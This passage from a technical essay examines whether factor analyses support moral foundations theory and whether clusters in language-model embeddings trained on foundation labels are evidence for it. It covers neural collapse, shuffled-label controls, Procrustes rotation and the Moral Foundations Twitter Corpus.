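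Wormley and colleagues modeled both at once, in five samples with 464,229 people in total. Their model improved the fit and changed the strength of the correlations between the foundations and many attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. *You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference*, an earlier conference poster by Wormley, Grimm and colleagues (2022), reported that the choice of model matters for predicting political attitudes. Wormley and colleagues have not settled what the two method factors are. A habit of calling things relevant could be a quirk in how someone uses the scale or a real tendency to see moral issues everywhere.

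Results from studies that use only one question type also suggest a format problem. Zakharin and Bates list earlier results in which five-factor models of the full questionnaire had CFIs between 0.68 and 0.88, while models of the 15 relevance items alone reached 0.93 or 0.94. One of the relevance-only results is from Doğruyol and colleagues, who compared WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Atari and colleagues say that study used the 20-item form, but if Zakharin and Bates are right that it used only relevance items, that helps explain why the model fit much better than it did in Iurino and Saucier's study.

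Even with one question type, response habits still affect the answers. Because the same habits then affect every item, they raise all the correlations together and can be mistaken for a general concern with morality.

### Seven domains and a political tilt

Zakharin and Bates began with a model of five foundations and two question types, then added factors until it fitted. They built it on half of their British sample and checked it on the other half. The final model's CFI was 0.963 in the first half and 0.956 in the second. They then fitted it to four other samples, bringing the total to 11,496 people across all five samples. The table shows the CFI in three of these samples. Each row's model adds to the one above, and the parameter counts exclude the items' averages.

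| Model | Adjustable parameters | 7,130 visitors to YourMorals.org | 591 Americans | 452 Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | 70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Plus two question types | 100 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Plus individualizing and binding | 131 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Plus two more moral domains | 142 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Plus a left-right tilt | 172 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
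| Plus a general factor | 202 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The two additional domains come from splitting loyalty and purity into two domains each. Loyalty to country separated from loyalty to one's family and group, and now includes an authority item about a soldier obeying orders. The items about disgusting and unnatural acts stayed in purity, while those about chastity and God's approval moved to a new sanctity domain, along with an authority item about men and women having different roles. Care and fairness each kept all six of their items.

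The tilt factor lets answers across all the foundations shift together. People at one end are more likely to object to rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing (a loading of 0.35) and less likely to think all children need to learn respect for authority (−0.54). Zakharin and Bates interpret the factor as a left-right dimension, though they could not rule out that it reflects a preference for social hierarchy or a wish to look good.

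The general factor raises the answers to every item. It might measure how much people care about morality overall, or only how readily they agree with statements. The questionnaire cannot separate these explanations because it has no reverse-worded items, where agreeing would lower the score.

Splitting loyalty and purity raised the CFI by 0.02 in the YourMorals.org and American samples and by 0.04 in the Chinese one. Separating the question types raised it more, by 0.06 to 0.07 in the first two samples and by 0.19 among the Chinese students. These gains depend on the order in which researchers add factors, but here most of the improvement came from accounting for influences that cut across the foundations rather than from revising the list of foundations.

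The final model is also very flexible. It has 13 factors for 30 items, and each item depends on five of them. It has 202 parameters, more than even an exploratory analysis with five factors, which has 170. Zakharin and Bates re-estimated the loadings in each new sample, so they replicated the arrangement of items and factors but not the particular values. They compared the model only with simpler ones. A stricter test would be to shuffle the items among the seven domains, keep the number of parameters the same and see how much worse the model fits.

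Cigán, Kanovský and colleagues (2018) reported in a conference abstract, *Five moral foundations as nonmoral residuals. An alternative model for MFQ*, that a similar two-tier model, in which items depend on broad and narrow factors at once, fit better than five factors. They concluded that researchers should distinguish only individualizing from binding morality. They treat the narrow factors as leftovers, whereas Zakharin and Bates treat them as moral domains. Both models fit better than the original, so good fit alone cannot show which layer contains the foundations.

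### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, wrote new items instead of remodelling the old ones. Their questionnaire, the MFQ-2, drops the relevance format. People rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The team started with 116 statements and narrowed them down over four rounds.

| Participants | Statements kept | Main reasons for cuts |
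|---|---|---|
| 840 in the United States and India | 90 | Weak link to the intended foundation |
| 971 in the United States, India and Iran | 71 | Lopsided answers, repetition, links to several factors |
| 1,549 in the United States, Ecuador and China | 50, including one new one | Weak links, repetition |
| 3,902 in 19 other countries | 36 | Links to several factors |

The theory guided these cuts. According to their supplement, Atari and colleagues analysed each foundation's statements separately and specified one factor for each. When they analysed the statements together in the second round, parallel analyses suggested between five and seven factors, and they chose six. The data are therefore compatible with six foundations but do not establish that there are exactly six.

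Atari and colleagues split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, because people disagree about what fairness requires. If two colleagues share a bonus, equality gives each of them half and proportionality gives more to the one who contributed more. Critics had said the theory neglected equality, and earlier research had found that beliefs about the two were separable. Atari and colleagues predicted a weak or moderate correlation between the two scores, and across the 19 countries it averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Equality was associated with left-wing views and proportionality with right-wing ones, so a single fairness score can average out political differences.

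The old fairness score correlated at only 0.33 with the new equality score and 0.20 with the new proportionality score, so the new scales do more than split the old one in two. The old and new purity scores, by comparison, correlated at 0.76. All six equality items are about how money, resources or rewards are distributed, and four mention money or income. None covers equal treatment before the law, which many people would regard as central to fairness.

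The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.979 in the combined data from the 19 countries. This overstates the questionnaire's fit, because Atari and colleagues had just removed 14 items that performed badly in the same data. A stricter model that applied the same structure to each country had a CFI of 0.896 and an RMSEA of 0.052. This fit is still much better than most results for the original questionnaire. But four of the 36 items loaded more heavily on authority than on their intended foundation, including one about the loyalty of a sports team's members. The three loyalty items about one's country loaded on the loyalty factor at 0.70 to 0.83, while the three about teams and communities loaded at only 0.10 to 0.37.

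Atari and colleagues tested measurement invariance with alignment, which counts how many loadings and intercepts differ noticeably between countries instead of requiring them all to be identical. Almost none of the loadings differed. For the intercepts, five foundations stayed below the usual limit of 25%, though loyalty was close, at 24.6%. Purity reached 39.5%, so researchers should be careful about comparing its average between countries. This weakens one of the paper's most striking findings, that purity scores rise more steeply than any others with cultural distance from the United States.

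The purity subscale of the old questionnaire also had measurement problems. In *Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, Crone and Laham (2023) studied 8,005 Christian and nonreligious participants and traced these problems to a single item. Atari and colleagues left out the old item about God's approval because it had served as a proxy for religious identity.

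The new data gave less support to the split between individualizing and binding foundations. Atari and colleagues analysed how the six scores cluster in each of the 19 countries and found only one cluster in 16 of them. Ireland and New Zealand had two, with care and equality in one and the remaining foundations in the other. Peru also had two, but equality was grouped with purity. They concluded that the split depends on culture.

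Response habits may have contributed to this result, because agreement raises the score on all 36 items. The original pool also included some reverse-worded statements, such as one saying that other people's suffering was not the respondent's problem. Agreement with that statement correlated at −0.35 with the old care score among Americans but at only −0.05 among Indians. Some Indian participants may have tended to agree with statements regardless of content, which would push all six foundations towards a single cluster. Carelessness or trouble with the wording could also explain the difference.

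### Independent tests of the revision

Other researchers have broadly confirmed the six factors. Doğruyol and colleagues found support for them in Turkey in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024), which also compares the revised theory with morality as cooperation. In a study of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, Wild, Fobi and Möhring also found support for the six factors but only weak support for the two broader groups (*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, November 2025).

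Wild and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Zakharin and Bates tested the new questionnaire in the United Kingdom and the United States. The results supported the six foundations, except that loyalty again split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. There were already signs of this split in the loadings from Atari and colleagues' own data. Because it has now appeared with two sets of items, it probably isn't just a result of how the items were worded.

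These tests are more informative than the original CFI of 0.979 because nobody chose the 36 items to suit the new participants. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) add a safeguard in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, a registered report, by submitting their plan for review before they have results. They intend to test the structure and its links with ideology, religiosity and personality.

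### Three defences of the theory

If the five-factor model were correct, its CFI would be close to 1 in a large sample, however weakly the questions correlated. Weak correlations lower the CFI substantially only if the model already has some error. The low CFI therefore can't be fully explained by the defence that covering the whole moral domain requires varied questions, which correlate weakly.

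The defence is therefore stronger in some samples than in others. Kenny suggests disregarding the CFI when the null model's RMSEA is below 0.158. In Zakharin and Bates's British sample, the five-factor model's CFI of 0.72 and RMSEA of 0.074 imply a null-model RMSEA of about 0.13, so the defence applies. In their sample of 591 Americans, the implied null-model RMSEA is about 0.18, so it does not apply, yet the five-factor model still fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.80 and an RMSEA of 0.085.

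The foundations do predict outcomes, which may matter more to other defenders than fit. In a mostly American sample, Atari and colleagues used the old and new questionnaires to predict 30 outcomes, including religiosity, empathy and support for redistribution. The old one explained 30% of the variance on average and the new one 37%. Part of the gain may come from greater reliability. Alpha was 0.67 for the old fairness scale and 0.87 for the new equality scale, and a rise of that size would multiply the variance a scale explains by about 1.3 even if it measured the same thing.

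A high percentage of explained variance also doesn't show that the theory has drawn the boundaries between foundations correctly, only that the answers are useful for prediction. If a researcher replaces the care and fairness scores with their sum and their difference, a regression predicts every outcome exactly as well as before, because the new pair contains the same information. The same is true of any five linearly independent combinations of the five scores.

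Predictions can support the division if each foundation predicts its own outcomes much better than the other foundations do. Atari and colleagues chose three outcomes for each foundation, and care and equality each stood out on only one. Care correlated at 0.63 with empathic concern, and equality at 0.56 with support for redistribution, both well ahead of the other foundations. But valuing benevolence correlated almost as strongly with authority (0.48) as with care (0.50), and valuing social justice and equality correlated more strongly with care (0.51) than with equality (0.29). Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart. A scale of group loyalty correlated at 0.78 with loyalty and 0.70 with authority, and collectivism correlated at about 0.6 with both. Purity was easier to distinguish, since it correlated at 0.72 with religiosity, compared with 0.53 for authority, the next highest.

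The theory's developers can also reply that revising a theory in response to evidence is normal science. It would be unfair to hold them to the number five. In 2011, Graham and colleagues compared the foundations to continents and said that one might turn out to be two, like Eurasia. Two years later they wrote that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or five, but "certainly more than one".

But if the theory allows any number of foundations above one, finding six adds little support for the theory as a whole. It adds more support for the specific revision, which the data could have contradicted. Equality and proportionality might have been strongly correlated, or the six-factor model might have failed in Turkey or Ghana. The evidence for the new list is therefore better than the evidence for the old one, but the evidence for the individualizing and binding groups has become weaker.

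### Five checks for claims about language models

The dispute suggests five checks for researchers who report that a model's geometry matches a theory of values.

Testing a taxonomy against a rival is fair only if both sets of categories are equally flexible and the test uses texts that weren't used to build the analysis. Flexibility matters because extra factors can improve the fit, as each one that Zakharin and Bates added did. For moral foundations, one obvious rival is a simple left-right dimension. If loyalty and authority lie close together in a model, a shared political slant in the example sentences might explain it.

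The format of the texts can produce a method factor. If a researcher illustrates care with short anecdotes and authority with general rules, a model may separate anecdotes from rules rather than care from authority. Illustrating every foundation in both formats lets the researcher distinguish the two. As with questionnaire items, a format shared by many texts can dominate the geometry even if it affects each text less than the foundation does.

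A direction found in social media posts should also work in speeches, in other languages and in other models, and researchers can test this invariance across samples. As with the purity scale, it may work only in part. If a probe ranks speeches correctly by how much they invoke purity but gives all of them higher scores than posts, the direction still works but the threshold for applying the label does not, and accuracy will fall for a reason unrelated to the taxonomy.

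Selecting items to fit a theory can make the theory appear to fit better than it does. Atari and colleagues removed statements that were linked to several foundations, which is sensible when building a questionnaire. A researcher who likewise discards every sentence that annotators assign to two foundations will get cleaner clusters in a model, but the separation will partly reflect the discarding. Reporting results for the discarded sentences as well would show how much the discarding contributed.

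Ask what varies. In a questionnaire study, people do. Put their answers in a table X with a row for each person and a column for each item, and subtract each column's average. The covariances between items are

XᵀX / (n − 1),

where n is the number of people and every entry is a sum over people. A study of a model's geometry usually starts from a different table, E, with a row for each text and a column for each number in its embedding. If every row has length 1, the cosine similarities between texts are

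EEᵀ,

where every entry is a sum over the numbers in the embeddings. The factors in the first case describe how people differ, and the geometry in the second describes how texts resemble one another.

A model may place "Children should obey their teachers" and "Children should not obey their teachers" close together because the texts are nearly identical, even though people who agree with one will tend to reject the other. Statements can also differ in wording but appeal to the same people. Zakharin and Bates's sanctity factor joins a statement about chastity to one about the roles of men and women because the same people tend to accept both, though the statements share little vocabulary. A model might well place the statement about roles nearer to the fairness item about treating some people differently from others.

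Factor analysis cannot detect moral beliefs that people all hold to the same degree. If everyone agreed equally strongly that torturing a child is wrong, their answers would not vary, so they could not correlate with answers to other questions. The statement would contribute nothing to a care factor, even though it is clearly about care. A model could still place it among other sentences about cruelty.

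Five clusters of texts in a trained model would therefore not make the five-factor model fit people's answers any better, and a low CFI does not mean that a trained model cannot tell the five topics apart. To connect the two, a researcher would have to show that people give similar patterns of answers to statements that lie close together in the trained model. The researcher would also have to rule out repeated wording, which could bring the two purity items about disgusting acts together both in the trained model and in people's answers.

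## What a labelled training objective guarantees

Training adjusts a model to make its loss, a measure of how badly it does on its training texts, as small as possible. If the same arrangement of embeddings gives the smallest loss whatever the labels are, then finding that arrangement is no evidence for the theory behind the labels. Two common losses for labelled texts have this property.

### Two loss functions

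Cross-entropy trains two things together: an encoder, which turns a text into an embedding z, and a linear classifier, which has a list of weights w_l for each category l. For a text with label y, the loss is

−log [ exp(z · w_y) / Σ_l exp(z · w_l) ].

The product z · w_l is the text's score for category l. Taking exponentials makes the scores positive, and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. With five categories, the loss is 1.61 if the model spreads its probability evenly, giving each label 0.2, and 0.01 if it gives the correct label 0.99.

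The supervised contrastive loss has no classifier. It compares texts with one another within a batch, which is a small random sample of the training texts. For text i, the loss is

−(1/nᵢ) Σ_j log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σ_k exp(zᵢ · z_k / τ) ],

where j runs over the nᵢ other texts in the batch that share text i's label, and k runs over all the other texts in the batch. Every embedding has length 1, so zᵢ · zⱼ is a cosine similarity. The researcher sets the temperature τ, and a low temperature magnifies differences between cosines. The loss falls when texts with the same label move closer to text i or when the others move away.

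Suppose a batch contains two care texts and one text from each of the other four foundations, and τ is 0.1. If one care text has a cosine of 0.5 with the other care text and 0.4 with each of the other four texts, its loss is 0.90. If the two care texts coincide and the other four are at a cosine of −0.25, the loss drops to about 0.000015. The calculation doesn't use the meaning of "care", so swapping the names "care" and "sanctity" throughout the training data would leave both losses unchanged.

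### Why the clusters are equally spaced

If the classifier's weights are fixed while the embeddings change, the cross-entropy loss on a care text depends only on that text's embedding and label, so the best position is the same for every care text. A network flexible enough to put any text anywhere will put them all there. This holds only if the lengths of the embeddings and weights are limited, since otherwise the model could keep lowering the loss by increasing them.

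The equal spacing comes from the shape of the exponential curve. Cross-entropy can also be written as

log [ 1 + Σ exp(−m_l) ],

where the sum runs over the wrong categories and m_l = z · w_y − z · w_l is the margin by which the correct label beats category l. Uneven margins cost more than even ones with the same average. Margins of 1 and 3 add 0.42 to the sum inside the brackets, while margins of 2 and 2 add only 0.27. A care text therefore does best where it beats loyalty and sanctity by the same amount. If every category has the same number of texts, none pulls harder than the others, and their points end up equally far apart.

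A short calculation shows how far apart K such points can be. Let each have length 1, and let c be the average cosine over all pairs. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

K + K(K − 1)c ≥ 0, which gives c ≥ −1/(K − 1).

The points reach this limit when they sum to zero. Three points then form an equilateral triangle, with cosines of −0.5, and four form a regular tetrahedron, with cosines of −0.33. The cosine for five foundations is −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees.

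*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that both losses reach their minimum only when each category sits at one point and all the points are equally spaced. The contrastive case is harder to prove because batches contain different mixtures of labels, and the best positions for one batch are not the best for another. Graf and colleagues summed the loss over every possible batch, grouped the terms by how many texts share a label, and showed that this arrangement gives the lowest total. They also checked this numerically with 12 points on a circle, in three categories. Over all 167,960 possible batches of nine, the lowest loss they reached was 12.12016, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

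Real networks come close to this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers with cross-entropy, using three kinds of network and seven balanced sets of images. They continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this phase, images with the same label drew together, and the averages for different labels approached equal lengths and equal angles, with cosines near −1/(K − 1). They called this neural collapse. Graf and colleagues found that networks trained with the contrastive loss came closer to this arrangement than those trained with cross-entropy.

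These experiments used images, but the proofs treat embeddings as free points with labels attached, so they apply equally to sentences about morality.

### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume a very flexible encoder. A large language model comes close to this if training can change all its weights, but much less flexibility may be enough. Suppose a researcher freezes the model and trains only a linear layer on its 768-dimensional embeddings. A linear map can send up to 768 linearly independent embeddings to any positions, so the layer could form perfect clusters from 500 labelled sentences under almost any labelling. It could not do this with 50,000 sentences, so tight clusters would then show that the labels follow patterns already present in the embeddings.

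The encoder's design can also prevent equal spacing. Graf and colleagues used a network whose last step turns negative numbers into zeros, so no two of its embeddings can have a cosine below 0. The embeddings fell visibly short of the ideal spacing with ten categories, where the ideal cosine is −0.11, but not with 100, where it is −0.01. The gap would be larger with five. BERT's embeddings include negative numbers, so they do not have this limit.

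Clusters remain loose when the categories are hard to learn. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of within-category to between-category variance of about 0.0001 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and above 1 for a subset of ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs. Moral categories are probably closer to the photographs, since people disagree about them more than about digits.

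Unequal category sizes can produce a pattern that looks like a discovery. According to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), examples with the same label still gather at one point, but the lengths and directions of these points depend on how many examples each category has. If there are only two category sizes and they differ by more than a threshold, cross-entropy gives all the small categories the same classifier weights, which researchers call minority collapse.

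Suppose a collection contains many texts about care and fairness but few about loyalty, authority and sanctity. If the imbalance passes the threshold, the three binding foundations would merge, and the result would look like the theory's two groups even though it came only from the number of texts. Contrastive training has a similar weakness. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that if one category is sufficiently larger than the others, and the others are equal in size, the smaller categories all end up at a single point exactly opposite the large one. A researcher can rule out this explanation by training on equal numbers of texts from each category.

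Both proofs by Graf and colleagues also assume that each text has one label, but a text about mutiny might reasonably have two, loyalty and authority. Adding the cross-entropy losses for the two labels is one way to handle this. If the five categories' weights are equally spaced, the best position for the mutiny text is then halfway between the loyalty and authority directions, with a cosine of 0.61 to each of them and −0.41 to each of the other three.

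Double labels can therefore bring foundations together. Suppose half the loyalty texts also have the authority label, half the authority texts also have the loyalty label, and the points for single-label texts don't move. The average loyalty text and the average authority text would then have a cosine of 0.61 instead of −0.25. This closeness comes from the annotators, who may have learned from the theory that loyalty and authority belong together, and the loss doesn't guarantee it. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) studies the harder case where examples have several labels and some labels are more common than others.

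### One set of sentences, two taxonomies

The next table labels six sentences twice, once by moral foundation and once by two of the types of cooperation that Curry and colleagues propose.

| Sentence | Foundation | Type of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A father leaves his baby in a hot car. | Care | Family |
| A robber breaks an old man's arm to get his wallet. | Care | Property |
| A man sells his brother's secrets to a newspaper. | Loyalty | Family |
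| A treasurer steals from her own club. | Loyalty | Property |
| A teenager swears at her grandfather. | Authority | Family |
| A soldier pockets his captain's watch. | Authority | Property |

Several of these labels are debatable, but both sets are reasonable, and they group the sentences differently. If we train one copy of a model on the foundations and another on the types of cooperation until each reaches its minimum loss, the first will have three clusters of two sentences, with a cosine of −0.5 between any two clusters, and the second will have two clusters of three sentences, with a cosine of −1 between them.

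The sentences about the father and the robber have a cosine of 1 in one model and −1 in the other. Each model's geometry perfectly matches the taxonomy that produced it, even though the two models group the sentences differently. A researcher who saw only one model could easily take its clusters as confirmation of its taxonomy.

### Shuffled labels and rival taxonomies

Even labels with no meaning can produce clusters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Standard networks still learned the training labels perfectly, without any change to the training settings. On new photographs, their error rate was 90%, the rate expected from random guessing.

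A simple model could not have fitted the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these networks are not simple in this sense, yet they do well on new data when the labels are real. A network that fits its training texts almost perfectly may therefore have learned something general or just memorized the label for each text, and only testing it on new texts can show which.

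The result also shows why a scrambled control and a rival taxonomy control test different things. The table is based on the assumptions that the categories are balanced and the network is flexible enough to fit any labels.

| Labels used in training | Clusters among training texts | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Yes | Above chance if the text predicts the labels |
| The same labels, shuffled | Yes, given enough training | Chance |
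| A rival taxonomy | Yes | Above chance if the text predicts the labels |

Suppose a model trained on five foundations labels 85% of new texts correctly. The same model scores 20% when trained on shuffled labels and 83% when trained on five rival categories. The 65-point lead over shuffled labels shows that the foundations can be predicted from text. Only the two-point lead over the rival categories could bear on whether the foundations are the right ones, and it might just mean that the annotators found the foundations easier to apply.

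The researcher has to shuffle the labels text by text. Swapping only the category names, so that every care text becomes a sanctity text and vice versa, keeps the same texts grouped together, and the model will learn the groups just as well. To test a theory's claims about which categories are neighbours, the researcher has to shuffle the order of the categories instead, as one can do with the value circle.

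Contrastive training is worse than cross-entropy at learning random labels. Graf and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and counted the training steps a network needed to reach zero errors. With cross-entropy, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the share of random labels. With the contrastive loss it rose much faster, and on CIFAR10 the network could not reach zero errors within the time allowed once more than 80% of the labels were random. Graf and colleagues suggest this is because each wrongly labelled example affects its comparisons with every other example that has the same label.

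A contrastive model may form clusters easily from real labels but fail to form them from shuffled ones. That difference is evidence only that the real labels are easier to learn. Researchers should report how long each model trained, because a model trained on shuffled labels that stopped early will look less clustered than it could have with more training.

A model trained on shuffled labels can still learn something useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training image networks on random labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when they were retrained on fresh images, because the networks had learned properties of the original images. A language model starts with far more information about its material. If someone trains it on shuffled foundation labels and then fits a new classifier to its embeddings using the true labels, the classifier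 may well beat chance. To measure what the foundation labels added, one would have to compare that score with the scores from a model trained on the true labels and from the original model, before any foundation training.

### What the loss leaves open

Papyan and colleagues found that networks tended to get better on new images as their training images collapsed, and Graf and colleagues found that networks closer to the ideal arrangement usually made fewer errors on new images. But this does not always hold. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a network that collapsed its training images without collapsing new ones. It also describes several settings in which more collapse in training went with worse performance on new data, including data for a different task. A plot of a model's clusters therefore means little unless it shows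 texts the model did not train on.

According to moral foundations theory, loyalty, authority and sanctity should be closer to one another than to care. But a model that has reached its minimum loss on balanced, single-label data puts all five foundations at equal distances, even if the theory's grouping is real. Equal distances are therefore no evidence against the theory. Unequal distances are more interesting than the clusters, because the labels alone do not produce them.

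Suppose care has a cosine of −0.10 with fairness and −0.30 with each binding foundation. The model may have started with care and fairness texts close together and not finished separating them. If so, the gap between these cosines should shrink with further training, and a researcher could measure it more directly in the model before training. The gap could also come from chance differences between training runs, which the researcher can check by repeating the training from several random starting points. If the researcher writes the expected distances into the loss, as one can do for the value circle, those distances become as predictable as the clusters.

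Researchers often measure angles after centring, which means subtracting the average of all the embeddings, as Papyan and colleagues did. This step can make foundations look opposed through arithmetic alone. With balanced categories, the five foundations' centred averages must add up to zero. If they also have the same length, each one's cosines with the other four must add up to exactly −1, in any model, trained or not. So if care has a centred cosine of 0.65 with fairness, its cosines with the three binding foundations must average −0.55. A researcher might report that the model represents care as opposed to the binding foundations, when the only finding is that care is close to fairness.

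Centring the five foundations during analysis guarantees that the cosines between them average −0.25, but it does not force the angles to be equal. Ten pairwise cosines that all equal −0.25 are a sign of neural collapse.

The loss also does not determine how texts are arranged within a category, except at its exact minimum, where all loyalty texts share a point. In practice some spread remains, and it can contain information that isn't in the labels. In surveys, for example, loyalty to one's country has repeatedly separated from loyalty to one's family or group. If a model trained with a single loyalty label separated new loyalty texts into the same two sets, the foundation labels could not have caused the split, but differences in vocabulary could have, because texts about countries mention flags and armies more often than texts about families do. To check whether vocabulary was the cause,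 the researcher would need patriotic and family texts with similar wording.

### Rotating factors towards a target

Psychologists studying intelligence had a similar problem decades earlier. J. P. Guilford proposed that every mental ability combines one of five operations, such as memory, with one of four kinds of content, such as symbols, and one of six kinds of product, such as classes, giving 120 abilities in total. According to Butler (1990), *A confirmatory factor analysis of selected factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect model*, Guilford's project tested the model in about 40 analyses between 1949 and 1969. The researchers first rotated their factors by hand, using graphs, and had trouble getting meaningful factors that turned up again in other data. Later they rotated the factors towards a target, the pattern of loadings that Guilford's theory predicted.

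The method is called Procrustes rotation, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed. If Λ is the table of loadings and B is the target, the researcher looks for the rotation T that makes

‖ΛT − B‖²

as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between the rotated loadings and the target. Because all rotations fit the data equally well, nothing in the data counts against the one that suits the theory best.

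An invented example with four tests and two factors shows how little a good match can mean.

| Test | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

One theory holds that tests 1 and 2 measure one ability and tests 3 and 4 another. A competing theory pairs test 1 with test 3 and test 2 with test 4. The rotation in the table is the best one for both targets. If a loading above 0.30 counts as a confirmed prediction, all four predictions of each theory are confirmed. The researcher can adjust only one angle with two factors, but 15 factors give 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 angles, which leaves far more room to satisfy a target.

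John Horn and John Knapp made this criticism of Guilford's work in 1973. They ran what was effectively a scrambled control: they replaced the theory's targets with random ones, rotated the factors towards those, and found about as much support for the random theories as for Guilford's. Butler reports that they concluded the factor-analytic evidence for Guilford's model was no better than the evidence for other theories of mental ability.

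Horn and Knapp also wanted researchers to report what proportion of the predicted loadings appeared, and what proportion of the loadings that appeared were "extras" that nobody had predicted. In the invented example, all the loadings predicted by each theory appear, but two of the six loadings above 0.30 are extras. Reporting the extras shows that the tests do not separate cleanly, but not which theory is better, because both theories have the same number of extras.

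Factors can look convincing even without a target. *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) analysed random numbers and obtained factors that seemed meaningful and easy to interpret. A measure of reliability would have shown that they were worthless, but two-thirds of the 46 then-recent papers it surveyed did not report one.

Horn and Knapp's result undermined the evidence for Guilford's model but did not show that it was false. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) later used confirmatory factor analysis to compare the model with an alternative on seven of Guilford's own data sets. Neither model fitted when the factors had to be uncorrelated, as Guilford had assumed for most of his career. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than the alternative.

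Other reanalyses gave mixed results. Butler describes a 1987 reanalysis of 35 of Guilford's tests that included a randomly generated set of factors among the competing models. Its conclusion was that 11 of Guilford's abilities could be told apart. In an earlier study of 46 tests, however, two of the five operations, cognition and convergent production (working out the one correct answer), were hard to separate. Butler fitted several models to three of Guilford's data sets and found support for Guilford's model when its factors were allowed to correlate, but also for rival models, including a two-tier model with broad and narrow factors.

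## Training a text embedding on foundation labels

In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) trained an embedding on moral foundation labels and then studied its geometry. Earlier researchers had found a single direction in sentence embeddings that runs from things people should do to things they shouldn't. Park and colleagues asked whether embeddings also contain a separate cluster for each category in moral foundations theory, and whether a model needs human labels to form these clusters. Training on the labels nearly guaranteed the clusters they found afterward, but they also published the similarities between categories before training, so readers can see what the labels added.

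### The tweets and their annotators

The labels come from *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, who collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and hate speech. They split each foundation into a virtue and a vice, which gives ten labels: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. A tweet can have several of these labels or be labeled "non-moral".

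Moral language is rare even in tweets on these topics, so a random sample would have contained little of it. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues scored the tweets by how closely their wording resembled words for each virtue and vice. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten labels and added 500 with scores near zero. Most tweets are therefore in the corpus because they resemble the theory's vocabulary.

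Thirteen undergraduate research assistants labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions, and at least three of them read each tweet. Ten of the 13 described themselves as liberal to some degree. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, their average answer was 3.67 out of 5 for care and 1.46 for purity, while politically moderate Americans average about 2.1 for purity. These annotators may have missed expressions of purity that a devout reader would notice, although people can recognize a concern they don't share.

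The coding guide told annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and not to speculate about what the author meant. For example, a secular liberal who writes that everything going on with abortion is reprehensible might mean that women are losing their rights (fairness), while a conservative Christian who writes the same thing might mean that abortion is a desecration (purity). The guide also lists anchor words for each label, such as "sacred" and "pure" for purity and "duty" and "law" for authority. These instructions make the labels more consistent, but they also tie the labels to vocabulary, which embeddings represent well whether or not the theory is right.

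Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the All Lives Matter tweets, pairs of annotators agreed about purity roughly 95% of the time. Nearly all of these agreements were that purity was absent, which would often happen by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20. Kappa for purity did not exceed 0.28 on any topic, and kappa for all labels together ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. Hoover and colleagues chose not to train the annotators to agree more closely, because they reasoned that disagreement may indicate that the link between a text and a foundation is "weak or even illusory".

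Majority voting hides much of this disagreement. A tweet gets a label if at least half of its annotators chose it, so a tie is enough. In the election tweets, 61% of the labels from an even number of annotators were ties. If three annotators each choose a different foundation, no label reaches half and the tweet is labeled non-moral. So the vote removes many of the tweets where the theory's boundaries are hardest to apply, much as dropping questionnaire items linked to several foundations makes the remaining factors look cleaner. About half of Park and colleagues' training tweets were non-moral, though many of those do lack moral content.

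### The training triples

Park and colleagues used SimCSE, a contrastive method built on BERT that represents each text with 1,024 numbers. The training data are triples of tweets: a reference, a positive that should move closer to it and a negative that should move away. Suppose the reference has the labels harm and betrayal. The positive is another tweet with the same two labels. One of two rules determines the negative:

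- The "opposite" rule picks a tweet with the opposing labels, in this case care, loyalty or preferably both.
- The "outside" rule picks a tweet from other foundations, for example one labelled cheating and purity.

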